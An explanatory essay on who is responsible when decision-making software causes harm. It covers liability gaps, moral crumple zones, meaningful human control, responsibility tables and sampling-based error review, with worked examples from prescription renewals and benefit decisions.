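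Causing harm isn't enough to deserve blame. If nothing on the pharmacist's screen suggested a problem, she did nothing wrong. People easily confuse causing harm with being to blame for it. Porter and colleagues note that NHS England has told investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether. An investigator who explains the difference can trace causes without accusing everyone involved.

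### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that a person deserves blame only if she controlled what she did and understood its likely consequences. Ignorance doesn't excuse her if it came from her own negligence.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, because "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Burton and colleagues).

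A physician who renews a prescription herself controls the decision and can find out about the patient. Handing the decision to software divides that control and knowledge among several people. The designers know how the software works but never meet the patient, and they can't state everything they intend it to do. A nurse may know that the hospital stopped the drug, but not that the software is about to renew it. Control and knowledge are less divided when software only gives advice, because a clinician still decides, but she may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

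Burton and colleagues also describe a *liability gap*, in which the injured person can't get compensation. Under English law, as they analysed it in 2019, a hospital must compensate a patient if a doctor it employs treats her negligently, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. Software can't be negligent in law, so the patient can't make this kind of claim when software replaces the doctor. She must instead prove that the hospital itself was at fault or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. A defect is hard to prove if the software went on learning after the sale. An employer could therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing staff with software, even if the software is more dangerous.

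Burton and colleagues propose making the user of the software liable for it, as an employer is for an employee. Parliament had already made insurers liable for automated vehicles in 2018. Under such laws, patients can get compensation without anyone establishing who deserves blame, so the gap in legal liability is much easier to close than the gap in moral responsibility.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

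When software causes harm, people tend to blame whoever was supervising it. Researchers call this person a "liability sink" or a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The test driver in Uber's fatal collision in Tempe was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber was also negligent, but it faced no criminal charge and settled with the victim's family out of court.

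Porter and colleagues suggest checking whether a role is fair before giving it to someone. The task should be clear, suit the situation, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A physician who must approve 200 renewals a day, with no time to phone anyone, has a task she can't achieve. If she misses the hospital's instruction, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.

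Ryan and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. Someone is answerable if others can reasonably ask her to justify what she did, and whether she deserves blame depends on her reasons. Asking for reasons before assigning blame makes staff more willing to report mistakes.

### Is there really a gap?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage". It argues that software can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with people. Designers answer for how they built the system, deployers for where they use it, and operators for checking its output.

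Even if software can't deserve blame, it doesn't follow that some person does. The designers may have been careful, and the operator may have had no way to learn the missing fact.

But people can be responsible for an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having decided to drink. Similarly, a manager who launches renewal software knowing that it has no access to hospital letters is responsible for that choice, even if she never hears of the patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that people can always trace an outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. This is possible in most organisations, because people chose the inputs and approved the launch.

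It may not be possible to name who is responsible for an AI agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that its owner may hide behind shell companies. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds it unclear whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who prompted it or the organisation that deployed it, especially when agents trigger each other's actions. An organisation can avoid much of this uncertainty by only running or dealing with agents that have a named person responsible for them.

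#### Decisions some people would never delegate

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe three main objections to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Machines may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge how much force is justified. There might be nobody responsible for a wrongful killing. Some critics also think it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however accurate the machine is.

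Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He may be a lawful target, but a person who saw him might hesitate to shoot. They argue that nobody can train a targeting system on every such factor or reduce human sensitivity to a set of rules. The second point is weaker than it looks, because current AI learns much that nobody has written down as rules. A system might well recognise that the man is bathing. But people disagree about whether to spare him, and an army that delegates the decision settles the question in advance for every such soldier.

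Wood and Rebera accept some delegation. They think a commander under heavy attack may sometimes let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles if she would otherwise have too many decisions to judge any of them well. This is a much easier case because the question of mercy doesn't arise when the target is a missile. By default, they still oppose using systems whose workings people can't inspect, and they insist that responsibility can move from one person to another but never disappears.

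### Does the system respond to the right reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also propose a test of whether people really control a system. Under their *tracking condition*, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false.

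One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Missing context breaches the condition in a similar way. Five of the 100 identical refill requests described earlier should have been refused because a hospital had given an instruction to stop the drug. Software without access to that instruction approves all 100. It is right 95 times, but its answers don't depend on the reason for refusing the other five.

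The condition applies to people and software together. If a nurse phones patients before their renewals go out and can stop one, the service as a whole can respond to the hospital's instruction.

A strict reading of the condition would also rule out physicians, because they miss things too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The condition is also ambiguous about what kind of reasons a system should track, a problem that *Reasons for meaningful human control* tries to resolve. It doesn't specify whose reasons should count, either. For example, a patient may want her tablets today while the clinic wants a blood test first. The clinic has to decide which reason takes priority before it can test whether the service responds correctly.

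### Assign the tasks before launch

A responsibility model is a diagram or table showing who will do what and what information they will need. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) use one to look for tasks that nobody has, that two people have, or that the right person hasn't been told about. In later work, they also ask what would happen if each task or source of information were late, missing or inadequate.

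The researchers tried this on software that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. Its training data held about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with 5% for the others. They found that nobody had the task of collecting data suitable for training, because clinic staff had kept the records only to treat patients. They added the task of compensating for the gaps and gave it to the developer, who had the skills to do it.

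The developer can only estimate the missing values, so the clinician also needs to know that the predictions are less reliable for deprived patients. Otherwise she could take the blame for a weakness she couldn't see. Ryan and colleagues have had encouraging comments on the method from experts but have not yet tested it on a real system's safety case.

A clinic that automates refills might start with a table like this:

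| Task | Who does it | What they need to know | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain hospital letters | Practice manager | Which hospitals send them, and how late they arrive | The software renews drugs that hospitals have stopped |
| Phone patients about unexplained gaps | Duty nurse | The patient's history, and how to block a renewal | The software has to guess what the gap means |
| Review a random sample of renewals | A physician who did not approve the system | How to get facts that are not on file | Mistakes go unnoticed |
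| Suspend the service | Medical director | The error limits agreed before launch | A known fault continues |

Naming someone in a table doesn't ensure that they understand the system. People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it step by step. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) proposes that those who make decisions about a system write a "Personal Understanding Statement". In it, they set out what they understand about the system's behaviour, the evidence for it, the remaining doubts, and why their understanding is enough for the decision. The statement draws on a shared "Understanding Basis", which makes the same case for the decision as a whole.

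The proposal is at an early stage, and someone who understands very little could easily have a language model write a convincing statement for them. Bloomfield suggests checking whether people can still defend their reasoning without automated help. A colleague could check the medical director in half an hour by asking which patients the software is most likely to get wrong.

### Appeals miss most of the mistakes

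The medical director can't suspend a service over faults that nobody has found. But ignorance is no excuse when it comes from negligence, such as choosing not to look for faults.

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 benefit decisions in a year. People appeal against 100 of them, and the agency reverses 40. That suggests an error rate of 0.4%. Reviewers then check 500 decisions chosen at random and find that 15 were wrong, which is 3%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

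0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) = 0.03 ± 0.015

So about 300 of the 10,000 decisions were probably wrong, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 450, and appeals corrected only 40.

Many people with a good case never appeal, and nobody is likely to appeal against a mistake in their own favour. A patient who asks for a refill and gets it has no reason to complain, even if the drug is now dangerous for her.

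The reviewers also have to gather facts beyond the file, or they will repeat the software's omissions. They can measure how much this matters by judging each case twice, first from the file and then after phoning the claimant and getting any missing documents. If the file alone revealed six of the 15 mistakes, a review limited to the files would put the error rate at 1.2% and miss about 180 of the estimated 300 wrong decisions. At 20 minutes a case, the extra enquiries would take about 167 hours, a month's work for one person.

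A random sample reveals little about small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants split their time between two homes, only about ten of them will be in the sample. The agency should review extra cases from groups whose circumstances the software is likely to miss, and leave those extra cases out of its overall estimate.

### Decide what each finding should change

Burton and McDermid argue that an organisation should keep testing its case for a system's safety after launch, a practice called *continuous assurance*. The organisation chooses indicators in advance, such as how often staff intervene and whether the system still operates under the conditions its designers expected. Ideally, some indicators give warning before anyone is harmed. For example, nurses may start blocking more renewals months before the first serious injury.

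When an indicator shows a problem, the organisation can gather more evidence, change the system or restrict where it works. Regulators can also prohibit systems that nobody can show to be safe enough. When the problem is missing context, the right response depends largely on whether anyone can supply it:

| What the review finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The missing fact is in a record the software can't see, such as a payslip | Add the record to the inputs and test again |
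| Only a person can find out the fact, but the file shows which cases need it | Narrow the system's remit and return those cases to people |
| Only a person can find out the fact, and nothing on file shows which cases need it | Have someone ask in every case, or stop using the system for this decision |
| The rule itself is wrong or unlawful | Stop at once and reopen earlier decisions |

The extent of a problem can also show who should fix it. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal under which a regulator would monitor automated cars in use. The regulator would work with the manufacturer if one company's cars had too many accidents, and consider changing the rules if every make had the same problem.

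The agency also needs to know how often its staff made mistakes before the handover. If they got 5% of cases wrong, software that gets 3% wrong is an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more serious. If they got 2% wrong, the sample of 500 is too small to tell whether the software is worse, because its range of 1.5% to 4.5% includes 2%. If the software also got 3% wrong in a sample of 2,000, the range would be about 2.3% to 3.7%, and the agency could be fairly confident that the software was worse.

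Agreeing on limits is easier before launch, when no one's budget depends on keeping the software. The agency might decide to return the work to staff if a review shows with 95% confidence that more than 2% of decisions are wrong, and to suspend the software immediately if a mistake causes someone to lose their home. The agency can do either only if it still has enough people who know how to decide cases by hand.
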